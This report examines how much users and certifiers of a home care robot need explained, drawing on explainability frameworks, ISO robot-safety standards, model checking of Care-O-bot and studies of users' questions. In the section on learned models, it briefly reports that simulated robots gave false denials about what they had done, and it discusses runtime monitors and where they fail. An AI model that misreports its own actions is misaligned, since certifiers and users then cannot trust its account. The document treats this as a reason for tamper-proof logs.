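A higher risk does not call for a longer explanation at every moment, however. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) notes that less detail may be appropriate in an emergency, when a long answer uses up time that people need to avert the danger. A woman on the floor wants to hear "I have called Anna and she is on her way", not how the detector classified her posture. She needs the more detailed explanation before an emergency happens.

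### Why there are no separate sheets for users and certifiers

Although the two columns look very different, Winikoff and colleagues chose not to sort their requirements by stakeholder. They argue that people don't fall into clearly separate groups, and they base this on an interview study by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*.

Hoffman and colleagues recruited 18 professionals, 16 men and two women, through their own contacts. All were mid-career or senior, had postgraduate degrees and had worked with AI or autonomous systems. The interviewers asked seven prepared questions, such as what the person needed to know about an AI system to carry out their responsibilities properly, and followed up on any cases that arose. Interviews averaged 23 minutes.

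At least 16 of the 18 had worked in more than one role. Four described themselves as end users, though their main job at the time was different. Participants often spoke from the viewpoint of a previous job or a colleague's, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way. In an earlier version of the study, *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems*, Hoffman, Klein and colleagues (2021) called the concept of a stakeholder misleading and recommended talking about roles instead.

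The interviews also support the idea that people need to understand different parts of a system to different depths. Only about half of the participants said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got. Several did not care how a system worked inside. They asked more often about the data that went into it and about edge cases. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. One participant would start by trusting a tool for simple data analysis, but added that "if it is life or death, you do not start with trust". The woman who gives up her pendant starts with trust, and she may not realise that this is a life-or-death decision.

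None of the 18 resembled her, though. Professionals change jobs and sit on purchasing committees, so they can be expected to have several roles. An 82-year-old and a certification agency are very different stakeholders, and the study gives no reason to think that they need the same depth. It is more informative about people between the two, such as the woman's daughter. She may have bought the robot, set it up and agreed to take its calls, and when she visits on Sundays she is in view of its camera. She also has to teach her mother about the door. Hoffman and colleagues found that people who train others need to be able to explain how a system fails, which takes a better understanding than using it does. The daughter does not obviously fit any of the five groups in IEEE 7001.

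Expertise does not determine what a person needs explained either. *Beyond expertise and roles* (2021) rejects sorting people by either expertise or role, and describes what they know separately from what they need to find out. If the older person were a retired electrical engineer, she would need the same facts about the door as her neighbour, but she could get them from a diagram of the camera's field of view.

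Luckcuck and colleagues likewise propose the same two types of explanation for users and regulators, one for past actions and one for things the robot cannot do. In their worked example, the operator of a rover in a nuclear waste store asks why it went to one waypoint instead of another. An inspector, checking that the rover will obey a safety rule, asks why it can't go to a spot near a storage drum. The rover's software answers the inspector by trying out the instruction without moving and reporting what blocks it. Asking the example robot "Why can't you see me in the bathroom?" would be as useful to the woman as to the certifier, but the certifier would ask it about hundreds of rooms and check the answers.

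Winikoff and colleagues still identify stakeholders first, but they do not assume that everyone in a group has the same goals. This is an advantage for home robots, because the standard would class both the woman with a husband and the woman without one as "users."

### From a decision to the facts it requires

The worked checklist depended on guesses about what each person needed. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) offers a more systematic way to identify those needs. It draws on human factors research, which has long studied what pilots and other operators need to know about automated equipment. That field divides *situation awareness* into three levels: perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. For an AI system, these become what the system did or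 is doing, why, and what it would do next or in other circumstances.

The content comes from goal-directed task analysis. The analyst breaks a person's goals into smaller ones and lists the decisions each one requires. For every decision, the analyst asks what the person has to know at each of the three levels. The woman's goal of getting help after a fall includes the smaller goal of always having a way to call someone, which requires a decision about the pendant every evening.

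| Decision | What is the robot doing? | Why? | What would it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman: can I leave the pendant by the bed? | It is switched on, charged and online | It has to see a fall to report it | It would not call if I fell behind a closed door |
| The woman: should I take my evening tablet now? | It reminded me at eight | A clock sets off the reminder, whatever I do | It would have said the same if I had already taken the tablet |
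| The certifier: can we approve it for people who live alone? | Which test falls it reported and which it missed | What the missed falls had in common | How often it would miss falls in homes unlike the test homes |

The analysis justifies giving the woman a little technical explanation. The robot has to see a fall to detect it. A list of limitations might well leave out this fact about how the robot works, but knowing it lets her work out cases that no manual lists, such as a fall behind the sofa or with a coat over the camera. Explaining it can therefore replace many separate warnings. The analysis gives no reason to tell her how the camera recognises a fall, because none of her decisions depends on that.

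Other researchers have used the three levels in a similar way. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) ties the first level to the user's goals and to what the user already knows and still needs to know, and suggests asking whether a decision is sensitive or critical. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) uses the levels to choose which parts of an automated car's reasoning to explain to drivers in unexpected situations.

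Sanneman and Shah also suggest testing whether the explanations worked with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which researchers stop a simulation without warning and question the person about what is happening. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), people answered three multiple-choice questions for each level. A more recent study, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, gave a version of the test to 100 people online, who watched replays of an automated car on public roads in Las Vegas.

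A researcher could do the same in a mock flat. When the woman walks to the bathroom and shuts the door, the researcher stops her and asks, "If you fell now, would the robot call anyone?" The method does not specify how many answers she has to get right or how to weight them, though a wrong answer about the bathroom should count for more than five wrong answers about the arm.

The analysis also depends on a complete list of goals. A pilot's tasks are well documented, but the woman might tell an interviewer that she wants the robot for fetching and never mention the pendant, because she hasn't yet thought of leaving it off. An analyst who looks only at her stated goals would then miss the most dangerous decision. Asking separately what can go wrong, as Winikoff and colleagues do, would probably reveal it, so it seems sensible to use both methods.

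### What a tick is worth

Even with both methods, someone has to decide when a description is adequate. Winikoff and colleagues say what the judgement should depend on but give no procedure or threshold. Two assessors could agree that the woman lives alone and needs to know about the door, but one might tick "limitations" because the manual has a clear sentence about it, while the other might refuse until she had answered correctly in the mock flat.

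The certifier can convert acceptable risk into a number of test falls, but there is no comparable way to calculate how well the user must understand the door. One could require that 95 out of 100 users like her give the right answer a month after delivery, but someone would have to choose both figures by judgement, and it isn't obvious who.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes an "explainability card", intended for users and regulators among others, that describes an explanation method and reports measurements of how well it performs. Such cards would make it easier to compare two robots, but they would not show whether the better one was good enough for a woman living alone. The wider field has not agreed on measures. *Explainability in Focus*, a report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly on a 2025 research seminar, still lists standardised metrics among the needs, along with evaluation that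 takes the context into account.

A more practical weakness is that the scoresheet has no line for the stakeholders, their goals or the acceptable risk. The assessor has to decide these before scoring, but a reader of the finished sheet sees only the ticks. If the daughter of the woman without a husband read a sheet filled in for the woman with one, she would see no sign that it didn't apply to her mother. Adding lines for the stakeholders, goals and acceptable risk at the top would fix this.

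Winikoff and colleagues assessed six systems: ChatGPT recommending activities for a city trip, a generator of medical images, a planner for a mobile service robot, a simulation of search-and-rescue drones, a method for explaining teams of learning agents, and a taxi scheduler. None of the assessments involves someone using a robot at home, and the accompanying descriptions don't state whose goals or what level of risk the assessors had in mind.

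The service robot, which performs tasks such as serving hot coffee with sugar, comes closest. It keeps a log of what it did and why. Winikoff and colleagues say it can reliably answer a broad range of questions, but its developers have to put the answers together by hand. A certifier can email the developers and wait, but an older person whose coffee has not arrived can't, so the robot explains almost nothing to her. The sheet records that the process is manual, but readers have to work out what this means for each person.

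The taxi scheduler's planning part can support reliable explanations, but one of its learning parts offers none. Winikoff and colleagues therefore prefer to annotate a single sheet to show which answers apply to which part, or to use several sheets if that becomes cluttered. This would also suit the example robot. Its fetching arm, pill reminder and fall detector could each have their own annotations, with a stricter standard for the fall detector.

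An assessor who ticks "why?" has established only that the robot can answer the question, and the answer may not help people. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff later tested explanations from a type of software agent that reasons with beliefs and goals. In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you do that?" contains six reasons, and an answer to "why your own card and not a colleague's?" contains two. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the narrower answers and trusted the agent more when it gave them. However, it was not clear that explanations helped at all, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

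Winikoff and colleagues acknowledge that only they had used the scoresheet, and no independent assessment seems to have appeared since. They would like people with different roles, backgrounds and levels of experience to try it. They also suggest using it in advance to set requirements for a single product, for a sector such as transport, or in regulation. For home robots, this could mean completing a scoresheet for fall detectors for people living alone before anyone builds one. Whoever completes it would have to decide how many missed falls are acceptable and how well the user must understand when the detector will miss one.

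## The view that certification should carry most of the knowledge

A safety engineer would prefer that the woman's safety not depend on how well she understands her fall detector. If the robot misses falls behind closed doors, the engineer would first try to fix the problem, and would rely on a warning in the manual only if that failed. On this view, the user of a robot that deserves its certificate should need to know about as much as a lift passenger, who knows the maximum load and where to find the alarm button but leaves the brakes to an inspector.

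Under this view, certifiers must have the knowledge that users would otherwise need, so the approach works only as well as certifiers can predict how a robot will behave in homes that no inspector will visit.

### Design first, guards second, warnings last

ISO 12100, the general international standard on the safety of machinery, sets the order in which a designer deals with a hazard. The designer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard by changing the machine, which engineers call inherently safe design, and then adds safeguards against any hazard that remains, such as a guard or a sensor that stops the motor. Information for use deals only with the risk left after both steps. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of the robot safety standard ISO 13482, follows this order. For most hazards, from static electricity to collisions, it has headings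 for inherently safe design, safeguarding, and information for use, followed by verification and validation.

Warnings come last because a person has to remember them every time. Suppose the woman who lives alone knows that the bathroom door should stay open, and remembers on 95% of her trips. If she gets up twice a night, she still shuts the door about 36 times a year. A sensor on the bathroom ceiling covers all 730 trips, including the ones she makes half asleep, and it also covers her sister, who is staying for a week and hasn't read any warnings.

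An engineer might treat the example robot's three limitations like this:

| Limitation | Change the design | Add a safeguard | What is left to tell her |
|---|---|---|---|
| It drops wet glasses | Supply a lidded plastic cup that fits the gripper | A slip sensor makes the arm put the cup down | Use the robot's own cup |
| It misses falls behind closed doors | Fit a second fall sensor in the bathroom | If she has been in a room for twenty minutes, the robot knocks, and it phones her daughter if nobody answers | It may knock during a long bath |
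| It cannot tell whether she has swallowed a pill | Add a dispenser that releases one dose at a time | The dispenser stays locked until the next dose is due | An empty tray does not prove that she took the tablet |

This programme is convincing for the cup, fairly good for the bathroom and weaker for the pill. The dispenser makes a double dose much harder, but her daughter can misread an empty tray just as she misread the reminder, so nearly the same warning is still needed.

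The new parts also have limitations. The bathroom sensor runs on a battery, which can run out. If the sensor fails, the twenty-minute rule is a useful backup, but it could leave her on a cold floor for twenty minutes. She might reasonably want to know that before she gives up her pendant.

The introduction to ISO's draft describes guidance on information for use as a supplementary "though equally important" purpose. This is consistent with putting design first, because the manual covers the risks that designers could not remove.

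### What the certifier then has to know

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) set out what such a certifier would need in their paper *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Winikoff, who later worked on the scoresheet, was one of them. They argue that verification compares how a system operates with what it would mean for it to operate safely. Nobody can check that the two match without enough detail about both, including the implementation.

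A certifier with only a brochure and a working robot could still test the robot, but testing only samples what a system does. Even two hundred successful runs cannot show that the robot never behaves badly. This is a good argument for giving certifiers the source code, which Winfield and colleagues placed among the higher certifier levels.

Fisher and colleagues also come close to stating the division of labour behind this view when they suggest that, for safety-critical autonomous systems, explainability might need to focus less on explaining particular behaviours to users and more on explaining to regulators how the system operates. They present this as a challenge for researchers and give no evidence about what users need.

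Their framework splits a system's decisions into three layers:

- The *reactions* layer handles immediate physical control. The example robot stops when a cat runs in front of it, and tightens its grip when a cup slides.
- The *rules* layer handles normal situations that someone has provided for, such as giving the reminder at eight or phoning the daughter after a fall.
- The *principles* layer handles situations in which the rules run out or ought to give way. Suppose the woman has told the robot never to enter the bathroom, and it picks up a thud from there, followed by silence.

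A certifier needs different kinds of evidence for each layer. Rules are the best suited to mathematical proof. Reactions involve continuous movement, so engineers have to use harder mathematics or simplify heavily. Researchers had applied some methods of proof to the principles layer, but Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it. A certifier could therefore know much more about the robot's behaviour in the phone call example than in the thud example.

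They propose working out what to check by looking at how society licenses people who do the same job. Their main examples are pilots, but the method transfers easily to care workers. A training course might examine a care worker on medicines and safe lifting. Nobody examines her on whether she would knock if she heard a thud behind the bathroom door, because everyone assumes that she would. For a robot, somebody has to write that assumption down and check it. Doing so might well have exposed the closed-door problem.

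The certifier also needs to know how much useful work to expect from the robot, because a robot could avoid dropping glasses by never fetching anything. Fisher and colleagues point out that an air traffic system can likewise prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft.

They apply the framework to seven systems, two of which work in homes. For the robot vacuum cleaner, they rate the potential harm as "none" and the complexity of its decisions as low. For a home assistant robot that fetches things, gives medical reminders and keeps its owner company, they rate the harm as medium and the complexity as very high. The medium rating seems a little low, given their warning that lives may be at risk if such a robot gives medicine incorrectly or fails to raise the alarm. They found little regulation of either machine. Authorities treated home assistants as industrial robots, medical devices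 or simply electromechanical devices, depending on the case.

### A proof about a fridge door

Researchers have also used formal proof on Care-O-bot, one of the home assistants that Fisher and colleagues discuss. The robot worked in the University of Hertfordshire's robot house, a typical domestic setting, and followed control rules that its designers grouped into behaviours with different priorities. *The Fridge Door Is Open* reports how researchers checked these rules by *model checking*, in which a program searches every possible run of a model for one that breaks a stated requirement.

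They translated the rules by hand into a form that the program could process. They left the sensor readings free to change, so the television could be on or off, the fridge open or shut and the doorbell ringing or silent, in any combination. A much smaller example, with two invented rules, shows how the method works:

1. **The rules.** If the doorbell rings, the robot goes to the occupant and announces a visitor. If the fridge door is open, it goes to the occupant and reports that. The doorbell has the higher priority and can interrupt a report about the fridge.
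2. **The requirement.** Whenever the fridge is open, there must come a moment when the robot has told the occupant or somebody has closed the door. In temporal logic, this is G(open → F(told ∨ ¬open)). G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".
3. **The search.** Each of the two sensors has two possible readings, and the robot is idle, announcing a visitor or reporting the fridge. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and the program follows every path between them.
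4. **The result.** The requirement fails. In the offending run, the fridge stays open, the robot sets off to report it, the doorbell interrupts, and the doorbell then never stops ringing.
5. **The repair.** The designer gives the fridge the higher priority and forbids interruptions. The requirement now holds on every path, provided that every errand the robot starts comes to an end.

The designer could instead have added an assumption that no visitor rings forever. Either way, the counterexample revealed something about the priorities that weeks of ordinary use might not have.

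In the published work, the researchers proved properties of the real robot's behaviours, their priorities and whether one could interrupt another. No amount of testing could have established the same properties. The difficulty is the size of the model. Each extra on/off sensor doubles the number of combinations, and fifty sensors give about a million billion, so anyone who builds such a model has to leave things out.

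Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, went on to model Care-O-bot's planner together with its surroundings. They verified four sample properties based on the system's requirements, then refined the model of the surroundings three times to make it more accurate and the results more persuasive. Such a proof is about the model, so a certifier has to judge separately how closely the model resembles a real house.

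The proof in the small example assumes that the fridge sensor's reading is correct, that the robot doesn't get stuck on a rug, and that the occupant is wearing her hearing aid. The published model of the control rules has at least the first of these gaps, since sensor readings enter it as free variables, whether or not they are correct. Such gaps are common. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (2016) notes that model checking of robot software abstracts heavily from the physical world and often covers only the decision-making. According to *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), most formal verification in robotics concentrates on the robot and its internal structure, which leaves out the person.

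A certifier could use the same method on the example robot to prove that once the fall detector registers a fall, the robot always makes the emergency call, even while carrying a cup or giving a reminder. That would be a success for this view, because the woman would never need to wonder whether her eight o'clock reminder could delay the call.

The proof would not help with a fall the detector never registers. Suppose the detector registers 99% of falls in open view and none behind closed doors, and that three in ten of her falls happen behind one. The chance that a fall leads to a call is then 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%, even if the step from detection to call is perfect. If she always left the door open, it would be 99%. A bathroom sensor might achieve much the same, but without one, the largest improvement available depends on her knowing that the detector misses falls behind closed doors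 and leaving the door open.

### When nobody wrote the rules

Care-O-bot had control rules that researchers could read and translate. A robot that runs on a learned model may have no such rules, because its behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings, none of which corresponds to "if the doorbell rings". Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) report in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that general-purpose AI models now show an astonishing ability to run robots, but that the more versatile machines remain glitchy.

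They illustrate the problem of reliability with a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of these would presumably be trivial, such as setting a cup down slightly too far to the left. The certifier has to know how many are not trivial, which the 99% figure doesn't show.

Learning also undermines assumptions that certifiers have long relied on. According to Fisher and colleagues, current approaches often assume that a system has a finite set of hazards, that people can identify them all beforehand, and that the set won't change during the system's lifetime. The first two assumptions are already hard to meet in a home. The third fails when a robot learns something new or its maker sends it a new model. The 3,000 test falls that supported approval for people living alone were evidence about the old version, and the certifier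 has to decide how much of that evidence applies to the new one.

Fisher and colleagues see two ways to check whether behaviours a robot learns at home still comply with the regulations. The robot can be out of service during the check, or it can keep working, though that requires much faster techniques. Taking a vacuum cleaner out of service for an afternoon is harmless. But if the robot also watches for falls, the user needs to be told that it won't be watching that afternoon, even though the check itself is purely technical.

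Engineers can also put a monitor around the learned part, a method called *runtime verification*. The monitor is a separate program that checks the system's behavior against written requirements while it runs. The monitor could stop the arm whenever it moved too fast near a person, without any explanation of why the learned model chose that speed. But Fisher and colleagues consider monitors unsuitable for requirements that the system must never break, because a monitor reacts as a violation happens. A monitor would also miss the fall in the bathroom if it relied on the same camera as the detector.

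A certifier also cannot rely on asking the robot what happened, because Bhamidipaty and colleagues recorded false denials in their simulations. Logs that the model cannot edit would be better evidence.

Research has concentrated on physical safety, the more tractable part of the problem. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with topics such as avoiding collisions and coping with hardware faults, and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions. Sárosi also found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

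### The revised ISO 13482

ISO 13482 is the standard that matters most for a fetching robot. The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. It describes their purpose as improving users' quality of life, "irrespective of age or capability".

The revision covers service robots more broadly, at home and at work. ISO has removed the clauses on robots that carry people, expanded those on wearable robots and added new ones on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts. An annex relates the draft to the EU's Machinery Regulation. The vote on the draft ran from August to November 2024. In June 2026, ISO still listed the revision as a final draft in the approval phase, due to replace the 2014 edition. The testing company Intertek advertises a webinar, *Service Robots,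 EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, on "EN ISO 13482:2026", so publication is probably close if it hasn't already happened.

The draft excludes many of the robots people own, because cleaning robots and lawnmowers have their own standards. It also excludes robots that are medical devices. The draft clearly covers the example robot's fetching. But whether a fall detector or a pill reminder makes a robot a medical device is a legal question, and the answer could put part of the machine under a different approval system.

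Most of the hazards in the ISO draft are physical harms a robot does to people, such as collisions, burns, pinching and electric shocks. A robot that fails to help, for example by waiting in the hall while its user lies in the bathroom, does none of these. The clause on autonomous decisions and actions may cover such a failure, but it is only about a page long in a draft of more than 120 pages.

Elsewhere the draft makes the user's understanding part of the engineering. A robot's control system must perform its safety functions with a certain reliability, and the headings on how to set that reliability list three factors: how severe the harm would be, how probable the hazardous event is, and whether a person could avoid the harm. The last depends partly on what the person knows. Somebody who expects the arm to swing to the left can step to the right, if she is quick enough. An engineer who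 assumes that an 82-year-old knows nothing about the arm and moves slowly should therefore require more reliable safety functions. It seems fair for the designer to do this extra work so that the user's task stays simple.

ISO gives its information-for-use requirements under most of the individual hazards and in a separate chapter on markings, the user manual and a service manual, so it already expects the person at home and the technician to read different documents. A consumer guide from the British standards body BSI says makers should mark every switch and control, supply a detailed manual, and print labels and instructions in the language of the country where they sell the robot. They should also make written information accessible to as many people as possible, using signs and symbols where these help.

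BSI's examples of safety warnings are maximum weight limits and the power supply. These are sensible for a machine that might tip over or catch fire, but a manual could follow them closely and still not mention the bathroom door.

### The case for explaining even less

Some researchers in social robotics go further than the safety engineers and argue that, at least in some situations, robots may not need to be explainable to their users at all. They draw on video games. The lead designer of *Civilization V* hid the numbers behind the computer-controlled rulers' attitudes because players who could see them would treat diplomacy as a sum to optimise. Hiding the numbers made the rulers feel more like other people. The researchers argue that a social robot also depends on its user's willingness to treat it as a character, and that explaining its algorithms can spoil that willingness.

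Work with older people gives the argument some support. The e-ViTA project, run jointly by the EU and Japan, developed a "virtual coach" to help people aged 65 to 75 live healthily, and they usually talked to it through a social robot. In preliminary experiments, giving people information about the system's sensors and framework seemed to make them less willing to accept the system. The researchers add that too much new information can confuse and frustrate older people, some of whom have trouble with memory and attention.

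They treat the user's safety, and the law on it, as a requirement that comes before any question of explanation. They also accept that people need to know what a robot is about to do when it moves around them. Their argument therefore depends on certification, because it is acceptable for a robot to be mysterious only if somebody competent has already established that it is safe.

This view is persuasive for conversation but much less so for the pendant. A player who misjudges a rival in *Civilization* only loses a game. Acceptance is also a poor measure here, because the user might accept the robot more readily if nobody mentioned the bathroom door, but she would then be more likely to leave her pendant by the bed. The e-ViTA finding is a good reason not to show her a diagram of the sensors, but it is weak evidence on whether one sentence about where they don't work would put her off.

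### Homes that no certifier has seen

The main objection to relying on certification is that homes and the people in them vary too much. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that safety is not a fixed property of the machine, because the robot changes what the person does, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next. For example, once the woman leaves her pendant off, a fall that the robot misses is more dangerous than a fall was before the robot came.

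Engineers usually deal with variety by limiting where and how a machine may operate. In a factory they can define the task, the workspace and the workforce. Lee replies that a robot which is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults hardly counts as a household robot, because its normal working conditions include older residents, children, visitors, pets and clutter. As a rough calculation, if ten features of a home matter, such as the lighting, the floor and the doors, and each comes in three versions, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, kinds of home. A certifier would have to stage about 177 million falls to test 3,000 in each kind.

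Certifiers can test a robot in a random sample of homes, or simulate the combinations of conditions that look most dangerous, rather than test every combination. But a sample mainly gives an average, which may not show how well the robot works for a particular person. A robot that leads to a call after 90% of falls across all homes might do so after 99% of falls in open-plan flats but only 69% in the home of a woman who shuts the bathroom door.

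Lee complains that the standard contains no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise between a person and a robot. IEEE Spectrum's introduction goes too far, at least for the 2024 draft, in saying that the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. The draft includes a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform, and example methods for evaluating braking distance and the boarding of lifts. But its contents list shows no comparable annex for a user who relies too heavily on a fall detector, so Lee's narrower complaint seems right.

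Lee also objects that older people, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. Writing the standard means deciding whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable, and these are value judgements as well as technical ones. ISO lists the engineering association IEEE, a world federation of engineers and two robotics associations as the outside partners of its robotics committee. National delegations could still include people who speak for older users, and the committee has links with ISO's own committees on assistive products and ergonomics.

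The draft shows signs of the problem. It refers designers to existing standards for body measurements and the speed at which people approach machines. Designers should consider, according to a footnote, whether these figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". This is a good warning, but it leaves each maker to find better figures. ISO's new project, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (working draft, April 2026), may not help much, because it would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, which work in places as different as factories and elderly people's flats.

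A certifier who cannot account for every home can still approve the robot with conditions, which might include an internet connection, a working sensor in the bathroom and no thick rugs. An installer could check these on the first day without the user having to understand them. But if the user later buys a thick rug or the sensor's battery runs down, the conditions under which the certifier judged the robot safe no longer hold, and the user may be the only person who could notice.

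## Whether lay users need less information or different information

If only the user could notice that a new rug or a flat battery means the certifier's conditions no longer hold, she has to know that rugs and batteries matter. Winikoff and colleagues suggested that she needs less information than the certifier about how the robot functions and which tasks it does badly. If that were the only difference, the maker could give her a shortened version of the certifier's file.

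The user needs to know some things that are not in the certifier's file at all. On an ordinary evening, she may need to know whether the robot has already reminded her to take her tablet, whether it is online, and whether it has phoned her daughter by mistake. The file contains none of this because the certifier closed it before these events happened.

Winikoff and colleagues' remark covers only the robot's workings and weak points, so these examples do not refute it, but they do show that a shortened certifier's file would leave gaps for lay users. Researchers have asked young people online, couples in their seventies and people in their eighties with a robot at home what else they want to know. No one took part in these studies as a certifier, so the evidence covers only lay users.

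### What people would ask a household robot

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people online and showed each four or five short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding laundry, cooking shrimp or feeding a cat. Each person also read two written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After every video or report, participants wrote two questions about what they had just seen and two more about the robot's task and behaviour in general.

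This produced 1,893 usable questions, which one researcher sorted into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79% of them. The right-hand column below gives an example for each category of what the user of the example robot might ask.

| What the question is about | Share | For the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | Which cup did you bring me? |
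| What it can do | 12.6% | Can you fetch the post as well? |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | Did you spill anything? |
| Why it did something | 9.8% | Why did you leave the glass on the counter? |
| The state of the home | 8.1% | Is there any milk left? |
| Time | 6.5% | When did you remind me about my tablet? |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | How do you know when I have fallen? |
| Its beliefs, feelings and opinions | 6.2% | Do you like working at night? |
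| Possible problems | 6.1% | What would you do if I fell in the bathroom? |
| How it decided something | 5.4% | How did you choose whom to phone? |
| What it will do next | 4.3% | Are you going to charge yourself now? |
| Technical details | 2.7% | How does your camera work in the dark? |

Technical details come last, which supports Winikoff and colleagues, at least about the robot's workings. Most people wanted plain facts about the job and the house and did not ask about hardware or algorithms. A certifier would have no use for most of those facts.

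People's questions also depended on what they had already seen. They asked about details of the robot's actions in 36% of their questions about written reports but only 16% of those about videos, because the videos already showed many of them. In the example, the user watches the robot fetch her cup and her daughter reads its log on Sunday, so the two would probably ask different questions about the same week.

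People asked only 17 questions about the limits of the robot's abilities, such as what would be too heavy for it. That was less than 1% of all the questions, whereas 129 were about whether the robot could do some additional task. A user can discover a limitation by asking for something extra and being told no, but asking whether the robot can fetch the post won't reveal that a closed bathroom door limits what it can do. The videos may have discouraged questions about limitations, because they were public demonstrations, mostly of robots succeeding. None of them showed a robot watching over someone who might fall.

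### The question that people rarely asked and rated highest

Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Questions about possible problems averaged highest, at 4.01. These cover what the robot would do in a difficult situation and how it makes sure that it acts correctly. Questions about why the robot did something came second from last, at 3.58, just above questions about its beliefs and feelings, at 3.53. These averages account for some people giving higher ratings than others whatever the question.

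The ranking is awkward for a field that has put much of its effort into "why" questions. The IEEE standard places a "what would you do if...?" function one level above a "why did you just do that?" function. If a maker could build only one of the two, these participants would apparently prefer the "what would you do if...?" function.

Questions about how the robot knows things scored almost as high as questions about possible problems. This is encouraging for the example robot. If the user asks how it knows that she has fallen, the truthful answer is that it has to see her. She could then realize that it won't detect a fall behind a closed door, without having to ask about its limitations.

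The differences are modest, though. No category averaged below 3.5, and the top and bottom categories were about half a point apart, slightly less than individuals typically differed from one another in how high they rated questions overall. Participants also rated only the questions they had written themselves, so the 4.01 comes from people who had thought of a possible problem. It does not measure how much the question would matter to someone who had not.

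### Novices asked about different things

Wachowiak and colleagues compared 76 participants who reported little experience with robots with 24 who reported more. Novices devoted 23.3% of their questions to details of what the robot did, compared with 15.7% for the experienced group, and 9.8% to the state of the home, compared with 3.1%. The experienced participants asked more about how the robot makes decisions, what it can do and, above all, possible problems. Their share of questions about problems was 4.6 percentage points higher, which, given the overall share of 6.1%, implies roughly 5% for novices and nearly 10% for the experienced.

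There is no clear sign that novices care less about getting answers, as they might if lay users simply needed less information. People with more experience rated their questions slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance, and liking robots predicted the ratings better than experience did. So the groups differed most clearly in what they wanted to know.

Novices asked about possible problems only about half as often as the others, though participants rated this category most important. Novices may have needed this information less, or they may not have seen enough robots go wrong to know what to ask. The second explanation seems more likely, because the robot in the video was the same for everyone and would presumably have failed in the same situations whoever owned it. The difference in questions therefore probably doesn't justify giving novices facts about the dishes and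 experts the failure cases.

The experienced group is also a poor stand-in for certifiers, since only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot. With 24 people, the group is small for comparing shares across 12 categories, and Wachowiak and colleagues report no significance test for these differences.

The participants' average age was 32, and the oldest was 73. They imagined a robot that would save them some housework, not one they would rely on to summon help. They also saw each robot only once, and Wachowiak and colleagues expect people's questions to change as they get used to a robot. Someone might ask at first what it can do, and a year later might ask why it is behaving differently from usual.

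### Reminders and alarms for older couples

*Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study whose participants were much closer to the intended user. The 23 participants were aged 65 to 78, and 12 of them had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that still leaves a person largely independent. The group consisted of 11 couples, each with one partner who had the condition, and one woman who took part alone.

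Mathur and colleagues showed them storyboards about a fictional home robot called Rosey. Each couple chose one routine reminder, such as to stretch or have lunch, and one emergency alert, such as smoke in the kitchen. They then heard four explanations for each. For the smoke, these were roughly as follows:

- **Past conversations:** You told me last week that you had left the stove on.
- **Sensor data:** The smoke detector went off, and the kitchen is hotter than normal.
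- **Inferred activity:** You went to the laundry room while your food was cooking, so the smoke may be coming from the food.
- **Confidence score:** I am about 95% confident that I detected smoke.

Participants discussed each explanation and rated how useful they found it. Past conversations received the largest share of the positive ratings for reminders, and sensor data received the largest share for emergency alerts. Confidence scores received the smallest share for both.

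The published percentages are shares of all the positive ratings in each situation, not the proportion of participants who approved. If all 23 participants had found all four types of explanation useful, each type would have scored 25%. The scores would have been the same if only four participants had liked anything and each had liked a different type. The percentages therefore show which types did better than others, but not whether most participants liked any of them, which has to be judged from the interviews.

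#### Short alerts that still contain evidence

In the interviews, participants wanted friendly, fuller explanations for reminders and short, factual ones for emergencies. One man said he would be annoyed if the robot spoke too sweetly while his kitchen might be on fire. Others wanted to hear only what was happening and what they had to do. One woman was surprised that she had chosen a different style for each situation.

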